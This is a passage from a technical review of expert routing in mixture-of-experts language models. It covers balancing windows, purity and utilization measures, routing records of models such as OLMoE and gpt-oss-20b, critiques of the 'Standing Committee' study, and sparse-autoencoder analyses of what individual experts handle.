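To see whether routing had changed, Qiu and colleagues recorded which experts the router chose for held-out text from each domain. With narrow windows, the router chose the experts about equally often on English literature. It chose a few somewhat more often on code or mathematics, but none had a selection frequency above 0.15. With wide windows, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text (instructions, law and literature) shared many of their most frequently chosen experts, and few of these were among the most frequently chosen for code. General English text had fewer experts with high selection frequencies.

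The router also became more confident with wide windows. The selected experts' combined probability was higher in every layer, and highest in domains where a few experts processed most of the tokens. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that routing follows the prediction task more closely, because the balancing terms favour flat scores and only the prediction loss rewards sharp ones. The balance loss doesn't require flat scores in general, as the previous section showed, but in a single-domain window its gradient does push tokens away from their preferred experts. The interpretation is therefore reasonable for narrow windows.

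Because these controlled experiments vary the balancing window, they support the causal claim that narrow windows suppress routing specialization by subject, which routing records of finished models can't support. The experiments are much weaker evidence about functional specialization. Selection frequencies would look the same if the experts selected most often for mathematics were interchangeable with the others, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialization more rigorously. Perplexity measures the whole model, so it can't show which experts the improvement came from.

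### A testbed with known domains

Specialization by subject is hard to measure when subjects overlap, as they do in ordinary training text. For *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a data mixture with very little overlap, using equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The languages use different scripts, so a single token is often enough to identify the domain. The standard model has one layer with 32 experts, four of them active per token, so each of the eight languages could have its own four experts. It has 270 million parameters, 50 million of them active, and trains on about 10.5 billion tokens.

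Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages. Falke and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to guess a token's language without seeing its neighbours, and treated a token as domain-specific only if the classifier was right and confident. Their reference router sends domain-specific tokens to the four experts reserved for their language and lets the model learn where to send the rest. With about half of all tokens classed as domain-specific, this router gave a lower validation loss than any fully learned router they tried. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the highest loss.

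The testbed has two main measures. Routing purity is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_d f_i^{d}}{f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the load of expert i and $f_i^{d}$ is the part of that load that comes from domain d. For each expert, the fraction is the share of its tokens that comes from its most common domain. In the eight-token example, sorted routing has a purity of 1 and mixed routing 0.5. With eight equally common languages, an expert that receives the same mixture as everyone else contributes 1/8. The measure covers only domain-specific tokens.

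Utilization is

$$\text{utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(f_i, \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

and equals 1 when load is perfectly even. Loads of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.85. Purity needs this companion because it gives every expert the same weight. An expert that receives ten tokens, all of them Thai, counts as perfectly pure and is also nearly useless.

### The window matters more than the method

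Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations that varied the window (1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences), the balancing strength and the balancing method. Besides the balance loss and offsets, they tested two methods that assign tokens to experts by solving a matching problem over the batch. One enforces exactly equal loads, and the other, Sinkhorn routing, reaches approximately equal loads by repeatedly rescaling the table of scores.

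With a window of one sequence, weakening the balance loss raised purity but lowered utilization by nearly the same amount. With wider windows, models could have both high purity and high utilization. Window width mattered much more than the choice among the four methods, all of which worked well once the window was wide enough. Models that scored better on a combined measure of purity and utilization also tended to have lower validation loss (rank correlation −0.80).

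Falke and colleagues followed the original proposal and used offsets only with the widest window. They found that offsets match the balance loss there, but did not test them in narrow windows. The evidence on narrow windows comes from Qiu and colleagues' two runs with offsets. The pattern held through several other changes to the testbed, including seven languages instead of eight, 40 experts instead of 32, and smaller experts in larger numbers. In a deeper model, purity was low in the first expert layer whatever the settings and high in the last, which suggests that a single window and strength may not suit every layer.

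The benefit of a wide window also depends on whether experts can process far more than their average load in a local batch. Some training systems, such as the Switch Transformer's, drop tokens beyond a fixed capacity per expert in each local batch. Suppose a device holds one sequence of 8,192 Korean tokens. With four of 32 experts active, the average load is 1,024 tokens per expert, but if every token goes to the same four experts, each receives 8,192, or eight times the average. A cap of twice the average would drop three quarters of them. Models with high purity had the lowest losses until Falke and colleagues imposed such caps. Models with strong balancing over small windows then had the lowest losses, because only they avoided heavy dropping. Widening the window while keeping a tight cap could therefore achieve little, or even do harm.

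How documents are packed into sequences also matters. Every sequence in the testbed comes from one language, so a one-sequence window has no language variety. Developers who pack unrelated documents into each sequence would start with a milder version of the problem. Falke and colleagues expect the difference to be small because documents in Dolma3, a public training mixture, average 1,650 tokens, so an 8,192-token sequence would hold only about five.

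### From scripts to ordinary text

Languages with different scripts are about the easiest natural text to separate. A router can tell Thai from Hebrew by a single token, whereas a token such as "function" or "cell" could belong to several subjects. The testbed shows that a learned router can sort domains when the division is obvious and useful, and that narrow balancing windows hinder this sorting. It doesn't show that subjects in ordinary English text are the right units of specialization, or that a router would find them.

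Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3 and compared the losses with the purity and utilization they had measured on the eight languages. The rank correlation fell to −0.28. They conclude that validation loss on ordinary text is too noisy at this scale to distinguish good routing from bad, and therefore argue for using the testbed. But the correlation would also be weak if a model's ability to separate scripts had little to do with its quality on ordinary text, and experiments with models this small can't show which explanation is right.

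A larger experiment supports the first reading, at least for the window. The model has 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the testbed model, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3 with windows of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in all three runs, yet validation loss fell as the window grew. The loss improved more on scientific papers and mathematics than on general web text, as one would expect if specialized experts were responsible. However, greater specialization in the larger model is inferred from where its loss improved, because measuring purity requires the testbed's domain labels.

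Chen and colleagues widened the window over time instead of across devices. The standard penalty multiplies each expert's mean probability in the current batch by its current load. Theirs replaces the load with a number derived from a running average of the expert's mean probabilities, which includes earlier batches. On text from six sources, including scientific papers, books and code, their router had sharper preferences for particular experts than one with the standard loss. But its loads were also mildly uneven, and the experiment changed the penalty as well as the window. The best settings gave the current batch 60% to 70% of the weight, so the running average reached back only a few batches.

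### Permission to specialize

A wide balancing window removes a penalty on sorting tokens by subject but does not reward it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model that requires such sorting. The router first picks a pool of experts for each document, then chooses experts for every token in the document from that pool. Balancing over micro-batches made training unstable, because the loss favored spreading each document's tokens across all the experts while the pool restricted them to a subset. Balancing over many more documents at once largely resolved the conflict.

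The comparison model had the same architecture and data but no document pools, and apparently the same wide window. Its router mostly grouped tokens by features such as whether they were prepositions or proper names. For most pairs of the 24 subject categories, it distributed tokens among the experts in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 would mean identical proportions). In the model with document pools, similarity was generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. So a model with a wide window can still divide tokens among its experts in ways that have little to do with subject.

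The stronger division by subject didn't improve the full model either. After 1 trillion tokens, the model with pools scored slightly higher than the comparison model on one of five groups of tests and slightly lower on the other four. This complicates the usual explanation of Qiu and colleagues' results, that wide windows help because experts come to specialize in domains. Their experiments show that a wider window improves prediction and increases sorting by subject, but not that the sorting causes the improvement. A narrow window restricts all routing that varies between sequences, so some of the gain from widening it may come from letting experts divide the work in ways that domain labels don't capture.

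## Routing records of trained models: do different subjects use different experts?

Researchers can easily record a trained model's routing by running text on several subjects through it and counting how often the router selects each expert. They have drawn opposite conclusions from such records, in one case about the same model, mostly because they logged different tokens and measured different things about them.

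### Reports from developers

Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) ran it on held-out text from the Pile, a public collection sorted by source. *Mixtral of Experts* reports the share of tokens that went to each expert in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer. The shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The only exception was a synthetic set of mathematics exercises, which differed slightly. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, often sending the Python word "self" or the indentation in code to the same expert.

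OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured each expert's specialization in a source D as

$$\frac{\text{tokens from } D \text{ that the router sends to expert } i}{\text{all tokens from } D}$$

Under uniform routing, each OLMoE expert would receive 12.5% of tokens. On arXiv and GitHub text, many experts were far above or below that share, and one first-layer expert received nearly all arXiv tokens. The shares were much more even on general web text. Mixtral stayed close to its uniform value of 25% for every source and layer. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this is because Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one finished model. But Mixtral also has far fewer experts, which leaves less room to divide up subjects, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also infer that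 OLMoE's experts have little redundant knowledge, but routing records can't establish this.

The *OLMoE* measure has another weakness: an expert that receives nearly all tokens from every source also scores close to 100% on arXiv. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, avoid this problem in their study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert $E_i$ and source u, they compute

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E_i \mid u)}{p(E_i)}$$

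The left side is the source's share of the expert's tokens, divided by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this equals the expert's load on that source divided by its load overall, so an expert with the same load on every source scores 1, however high that load is. Over about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile sources, most values were close to 1, although some experts scored much higher on GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the experts' specialities don't match the Pile's sources, and argue that experts respond to finer features instead. However, they test against an extreme alternative, in which each source has a few dedicated experts and the rest receive almost none of its tokens. A milder division, with experts receiving perhaps one and a half times their usual share from some sources, would be harder to rule out.

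DeepSeek's evidence comes from two 16-billion-parameter test models, not from the released DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares their expert loads on three Pile sources and finds clearer specialization in the model balanced with offsets than in the one balanced with a loss. It attributes the difference to the offsets balancing load over a whole batch, while the loss balances it within each sequence. Results from smaller models support this explanation, but only for prediction. At 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with a balance loss over single sequences, and 2.253 with either offsets or a balance loss over the batch.

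However, in *DBES*, a comparison of released models, DeepSeek-R1 (built on V3) had the lowest scores on measures of specialization, while Qwen3-30B's routing was more clearly divided by domain. The models differ in too many ways to show which balancing method is better, and even a fixed hash can maximize one of the *DBES* measures. *MoE Lens* (2026) also found little division by subject in the earlier DeepSeekMoE. For any domain, the router selected only a few experts much more often than uniform routing would, and most experts showed hardly any preference.

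### The Standing Committee study

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the most direct case against division by subject. They report that a "Standing Committee" of a few experts does most of the work in every domain. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 routed experts per layer, six active, plus two shared experts) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts, eight active). Their text came from MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. For each layer, the procedure was:

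1. Record the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token of each question.
2. Average these over the questions in each domain, and rank the experts by average weight.
3. Keep the top k experts for each domain, where k is the number the model uses per token.
4. Compare the domains' lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either.
5. Find the experts that are in the top k in more than 80% of domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
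6. Of these, keep as the committee those that no other expert beats on both average rank and consistency of rank.

The average similarity was 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have had nearly identical lists. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one expert on average and have a similarity of about 0.07. The lowest similarity was 0.53, in Qwen3.

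In the layers that Wang and colleagues highlight, committees had two to five experts. The most dominant committee, four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, received 70.5% of the routing weight. They conclude that specialization is much less common than people believe, and that balance losses may work against a natural tendency to centralize.

The overlap is large, but the 70.5% is only slightly more than equal weighting would give. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six routed experts per token, so if the router always chose the same six and weighted them equally, any four of them would hold 4/6, or 66.7%. Similarly, the five-member committee in Qwen3 held 67.0%, where an equal split among eight would give 62.5%. The committees therefore hold a large share mainly because the router keeps selecting them, and much less because it gives them more weight than the other selected experts.

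The same applies to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert has all the weight. If k of N experts share the weight equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is 1 − k/N. That gives 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The measured averages were 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang and colleagues interpret Qwen3's higher value as a sign that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominance of a few, but choosing eight experts from 128 instead of 64 would by itself raise the coefficient.

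The size of a committee also depends on the selection rule. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert ranked first in all nine domains. No other expert could match its rank or be more consistent, so the committee has only one member, even if the domains share many other experts. Small committees are therefore weak evidence that the shared core is small.

### Why the last token matters

These records describe routing only at the final token of each exam question, which is an unusual position. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". Wang and colleagues don't give their prompt format, but if their prompts shared an ending, the router received the same token at the end of every question. *OpenMoE* found that routers are often very sensitive to token identity, so the lists could overlap almost completely even in a model that routed the other tokens by subject.

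The next token could have a similar effect. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the current input token. At the end of a multiple-choice question, the predicted token is usually a letter from A to D, whatever the subject.

The study also has signs that subject affects routing. Domains were included only if their questions formed a sufficiently distinct cluster by routing, and all nine met this criterion. The router's probabilities apparently differ between subjects even at the last token, although the highest-ranked experts are nearly the same.

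Routing at one position is also weak evidence about overall load. If the same eight experts handled every token in OLMoE, each would receive eight times the average load, and MaxVio, which measures the busiest expert's excess load relative to the average, would be 7. OLMoE's developers found nothing like this on web text. But if each question had 100 tokens, and the router always sent the last one to the same eight experts and spread the other 99 evenly over all 64, those eight would each receive 13.4% of tokens instead of the average 12.5%, and MaxVio would be only 0.07. A committee of experts can therefore handle every final token while load stays almost perfectly balanced, and a balance loss would do very little to discourage this.

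This largely reconciles the two readings of OLMoE. Its developers counted expert selections over all tokens, in sources as different as arXiv papers, GitHub code and books. The Standing Committee study averaged routing weights at the end of questions in a single format. Both results can be correct, but only the developers' counts show how the model routes ordinary text on different subjects.

Wang and colleagues also report a case study of individual words, which must use other positions. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee experts across several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They interpret these committee experts as a core that controls reasoning and syntax. But the same pattern would appear if the router simply sent each common word to its usual experts, even if those experts controlled nothing.

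### The check on web text

Wang and colleagues tested whether the format of MMLU was responsible by repeating the procedure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on C4, a large collection of web pages. They took 100 samples in each of ten languages, each at most 512 tokens long. Committees of one to four experts appeared again and received 12% to 66% of the routing weight in the 14 layers they report.

The samples have no exam prompt, so a fixed question ending can't explain these committees. However, the "domains" are now four groups of languages (European, Asian, Middle Eastern, and a last group of English and Russian), not subjects, so the results don't show whether chemistry and law use the same experts. Some experts do rank highly across languages, which is notable because *OpenMoE* found a relatively clear division of experts by natural language. The study gives no Jaccard similarity for these groups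 either. Many samples were shorter than the limit and probably ended with a full stop, so the final tokens may still have had much in common.

The members of the committees are more informative than their size. In the same 14 layers, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total, and only eight of them also appear in the C4 committee for their layer. Eight layers have one member in common and six have none. Random committees of the same sizes would share only about one member over all 14 layers, so a few experts, such as expert 60 in layer 10, do seem to be widely used. But most committee members change with the kind of text, which doesn't fit well with a single core that serves every input. (An expert can drop out of the committee and still rank in the top six, so the true overlap may be larger.)

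The committee also changes with k, the number of experts used per token. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, the new committees kept 39% of the original members. With four experts they kept 17%, and with 12 or 16 they kept less than 30%. Some turnover is expected because changing k alters what every layer computes, but this much is surprising if the committee is a stable backbone.

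### The masking test

Wang and colleagues also disabled committees to test whether the model relies on them. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they set the routing weights of one layer's committee to zero, rescaled the remaining weights, and had the model answer MMLU questions. The table shows these results with each committee's size and the weight it held.

| Masked layer | Experts masked | Weight held | Correct | No answer |
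|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 34.8% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 56.7% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 2 | 34.3% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 2 | 46.3% | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

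Removing between one and four experts from a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 0.39 to 0.12 in layer 2, 0.09 in layer 10 and 0.03 in layer 26, the three layers that Wang and colleagues present as representative. In the full set of layers, the highest share after removal was 0.19. Such a large drop from removing so few experts shows that they matter for the model's answers.

The masking results don't show that these experts matter because they belong to a committee. The paper acknowledges that it didn't compare them with the results of masking random experts, or other experts that the router selects equally often. Masking any heavily weighted experts in the same layer might do as much damage. The table gives some reason to suspect this, because the damage grows fairly steadily with depth and has little relation to the committee's size or weight. For example, masking one expert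 with 23.6% of the weight in layer 10 did more harm than masking four with a combined 66.3% in layer 3.

With layer 26 masked, only about 5% of the responses that counted as answers were correct (0.03 out of 0.62). MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost only knowledge or reasoning would still get about 25% right by guessing. The lower score suggests a general breakdown, in which the masking probably also disrupted the model's ability to produce a valid answer.

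The results also combine all subjects. Separate scores for the nine domains could show whether the committee serves every domain. If it does, masking it should hurt performance in all nine to a similar degree, whereas masking an expert that specializes in one subject should mainly hurt performance in that subject. Other researchers have run removal tests with better controls, though not on these committees.

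### Counts and routing weight can disagree

The developers' records mostly count selections, while the Standing Committee study adds up routing weight. Suppose a layer has four experts, two active per token, and receives eight tokens. The first four tokens use experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other four use experts 3 and 4 with weights of 0.5 each.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
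|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens received | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total routing weight | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

MaxVio is 0 for the token counts and (3.6 − 2)/2 = 0.8 for the total weights, which average 2. Expert 2 receives its full share of tokens but has little influence on the output unless its outputs are unusually large.

Balancing with offsets can create such a gap, because offsets affect selection but not routing weights. In some layers of Kimi K3, the offsets override the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens and occasionally promote experts that the router ranks below 400th, according to a blog post by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026). Selection counts in these layers therefore partly reflect the balancing rule as well as the router's scores.

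An earlier 2026 blog post by Li, Jin and colleagues proposes computing MaxVio on both quantities. They trained models with about 50 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. After 40,000 training steps, they examined one with 512 experts per layer, eight of them active. They also measured the router's margin on each token, the gap between the scores of the first and eighth selected experts before the softmax. With a margin of m, the first expert's weight is $e^m$ times the eighth's, so it is about 1.1 times as large at a margin of 0.1 and about 20 times at a margin of 3.

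In early layers, margins were small and the selected experts were nearly tied. Li and colleagues call this under-specialization, and argue that such a layer can have perfectly even token counts while its experts remain redundant. In later layers, a minority of experts tended to receive a dominant share of the routing weight, an imbalance that token counts can miss.

Near-ties show that the router barely distinguishes the selected experts, but the experts still may not be interchangeable. The contrast between layers may also depend on the training setup. This model used a balance loss over single sequences, which discourages routing by subject, and it was much sparser than Mixtral or OLMoE.

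The post's main subject is router z-loss, a penalty that keeps the router's scores from growing so large that they cause numerical errors. For T tokens and N experts, with $h_{t,j}$ the score of expert j on token t, it is

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_{t,j}}\right)^2$$

The z-loss formula doesn't include expert loads, although some developers treat it as a balancing tool. With four experts, equal scores of −1.386 make the sum inside the logarithm 1 and the penalty 0. A score of 0 for expert 1 and −20 for the others also gives a penalty of almost exactly 0. The equal scores give every expert the same probability, while the second set gives expert 1 nearly all of it. If the router gives that second set of scores to every token, the layer has collapsed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, large z-loss coefficients caused the experts in the last layer to collapse,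 although the same penalty helped the first layers.

Even total routing weight can overstate what an expert contributes, because the layer multiplies that weight by the expert's output. In models with 768 experts per layer, Jin and colleagues found that the norm (overall size) of the routed experts' weight matrices in early layers fell below a tenth of its starting value. Load measures eventually looked normal, but disabling all the routed experts in an affected layer hardly changed the model's quality.

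## Evidence that experts divide inputs by finer features than subject

Routing that looks nearly the same for every subject can still be highly organized. A router might send closing brackets to one expert and units of measurement to another. Both occur in physics papers, program code and recipes, so counts by subject would show little difference between the experts. Several studies from 2026 argue that trained routers divide tokens in some way finer than by subject, although they disagree about whether the tokens that reach a single expert have anything in common.

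### Similar token vectors get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. The router multiplies each token vector by a matrix, so a small change in the vector can change the scores only slightly. Let W be the router's matrix, $x_s$ and $x_t$ the vectors of two tokens, and Π a projection that keeps only the main directions of the token vectors, those that account for most of their size. I − Π keeps everything else. Then

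$$\|W x_s - W x_t\| \le \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_s - x_t)\| + \|W(I-\Pi)(x_s - x_t)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their vectors along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch any such distance. The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small. Two tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores, and usually get the same experts.

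Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layer of five models by comparing all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts. Pairs with similar vectors had similar scores, while pairs with very different vectors could have similar or different scores. Whole passages of web text and mathematics followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues call similar vectors "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use in their abstract, but the results support only sufficiency, since tokens with different vectors can share experts.

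The inequality holds for any matrix, including a random one, so it isn't evidence that training has produced a useful division. It also limits only the scores, and a tiny change in scores can alter the selection when two experts are nearly tied. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 and dropped the rest. Most tokens kept the same top expert, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

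On this account, the router sends chemistry and law to different experts only if earlier layers have already given their tokens different vectors. Those vectors depend on context as well as on the word. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers the two uses shared fewer experts. *OpenMoE* had found that routing hardly depends on context, but Wang and colleagues attribute that result to the model having had too little training.

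### How a balance loss can cancel what tokens share

Token vectors often share a large component. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the router's weights are (0.3, 1) for expert A and (0, −1) for expert B. Expert A scores 4 and 2 on the two tokens, and expert B scores −1 and 1. Both tokens go to A, because the shared 10 adds 3 to A's score and nothing to B's. If B's weights were (0.3, −1), the shared component would add 3 to both experts' scores. B would then score 2 and 4, and the second token would go to B.

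Wang and colleagues' second proposition is that a balance loss pushes the router towards letting the shared component add equally to every expert's score. They write each token vector as μ + $ξ_t$, where μ is the shared component and the $ξ_t$ average to zero. In their proof, they ignore the prediction loss and replace the usual balance loss with the squared differences between each expert's mean probability and 1/N, which leaves out the token counts. They also assume that all scores are close to zero, so that the softmax is almost linear. An expert's mean probability then exceeds 1/N in proportion to how much more μ adds to its score than to the average expert's. The simplified loss is smallest when μ adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the probabilities nor the selection.

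The assumption of small scores is strong, since it means the router scores all experts almost equally on every token. If the proposition still roughly holds in real training, a balance loss need not weaken specialization. When the balancing window holds varied text, the shared component is whatever all text has in common, and a router that ignores it can still respond to differences. When the window holds only code, the shared component includes whatever marks the text as code, and it changes when the next window holds something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why narrow windows suppress routing by subject, but they didn't train models to test it.

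Their evidence from finished models comes from comparing gpt-oss-20b, which they say had a balance loss, with Trinity-Mini, which uses offsets. In gpt-oss-20b, the token vectors within a text become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, because its weights respond only weakly to the direction the vectors share. Trinity-Mini's router doesn't suppress the shared direction in this way. But Trinity-Mini's token vectors don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress, and its developers used a different optimizer (Muon instead of AdamW). DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture, show a similar contrast, but they too differ in both optimizer and balancing method. The contrast may also have a simpler explanation. When a shared component gives one expert a constant advantage, an offset can cancel it, so the router's weights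 don't have to.

### Routing that doesn't follow the content

Even if token vectors fully explain routing, people may not be able to interpret it. Wang and colleagues recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load. When different models solved the same problem, these sets overlapped by about 60% (Jaccard similarity). The overlap was about the same when one model solved different problems, and clearly higher when the same model solved the same problem again. Changing which model wrote the solution therefore altered routing about as much as changing the problem.

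This doesn't show that the problem has no effect. Every comparison held either the author or the problem fixed, so the overlap when both change is unknown. If it fell to 40%, for example, both would matter. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without a chance level. If every solution used all experts equally, 80% of the experts would handle 80% of the load, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%. Real solutions use experts less evenly, so the true chance level is lower.

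Routing on a prompt also poorly predicted routing on the answer. In Ling-mini, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as requests for different concepts in the same style. The paired prompts used nearly the same experts, but for some pairs expert use diverged sharply once the model began to answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from Humanity's Last Exam and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used the same experts until generation started. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because gpt-oss-20b opens all its answers in much the same way, and the late layers are already computing those first words.

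### One domain per expert or many unrelated features

Text contains far more fine-grained features, such as injuries, circuit parts and closing brackets, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues contrast two hypotheses about which features an expert handles. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, each expert handles related features, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, which they favor, each expert handles unrelated features. For example, one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises, the names of electronic components, the endings of brand names, and notation in code and science.

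Researchers give two reasons to expect experts to divide inputs by finer features than subject. First, features that seldom occur together can share a network without interfering much, so putting unlike features in the same expert may help. Second, a balance loss computed over a narrow window leaves every expert with pieces of many subjects.

To identify features, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token vector as a short list of active features:

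1. An encoder multiplies the token vector by a matrix and gets one activation per feature. There are 32,768 features for OLMoE-1B-7B and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b.
2. It keeps only the largest activations, 32 per token for OLMoE and about 64 or 128 for gpt-oss-20b, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one learned direction for each active feature, in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes the squared error.

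Because so few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something that people can name.

Lasy and colleagues then trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict from the active features whether the router would select that expert. They scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that the classifier predicts), and averaged the scores over experts.

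| Basis for prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the token vector | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The current token is a poor predictor of routing in gpt-oss-20b, so the router in this layer does not act like a hash of the token. The evidence that autoencoder features predict routing better than the raw token vector is weaker. Averaged over the five layers tested, F1 was 0.65 with the features and 0.59 with the vector's largest entries. At layer 16, where the autoencoder rebuilds vectors least accurately, the features did worse, at 0.44 against 0.56. Even a large advantage would show only that the features efficiently summarize whatever drives routing.

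The cluster test addresses the two hypotheses more directly. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much deleting each feature would lower an expert's score relative to the cutoff for selection, and kept the 20 most influential features for each expert. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features placed at random among 50 equal clusters would occupy 16.6 on average.

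The result is good evidence against very narrow experts. But requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a demanding standard, since a real medical expert's features could easily spread over several of the 50 clusters. A bigger problem is that a router assigning features to experts arbitrarily would also give each expert an unrelated collection. The only evidence in this test that the assignment isn't arbitrary is the gap between 11 and 16.6, and the 16.6 baseline would be lower if the clusters were unequal in size.

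Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that a wide spread could mean inefficient or inexplicable routing, but argue that mixture-of-experts models perform well and that people can understand their method's descriptions. The performance argument is weak, because models can perform fairly well even when the router divides inputs arbitrarily. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that hash routing and fixed random routing raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.2 points in small models with a perplexity of about 34, although *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing did substantially worse than a learned router.

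The descriptions are stronger evidence. For each expert, a language model received text examples grouped by 45 features, including some in which a feature was active but the router didn't select the expert, and described when the router selects that expert. A different language model then used each description to predict which of 100 unseen passages contained tokens that the expert had processed; 15 did. Mean F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26. Descriptions written from whole passages, without the autoencoder, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the features account for only part of the improvement over the token list. Precision was only 0.47, so more than half of the passages judged to fit a description contained no tokens that the expert had processed.

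### Experts that look more coherent

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report much clearer specialization in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that experts specialize in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also had a language model describe each expert, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1. But half of their test passages were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. They also selected passages in which the expert had its strongest effect on the token vector, and these may be alike even if the expert's other inputs are varied. When Lasy and colleagues tried this method on a broader sample of the tokens each expert processed, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

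Herbst and colleagues also sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. However, splitting clusters into smaller ones can never reduce this kind of measure, so some of the increase would appear regardless of what the experts did.

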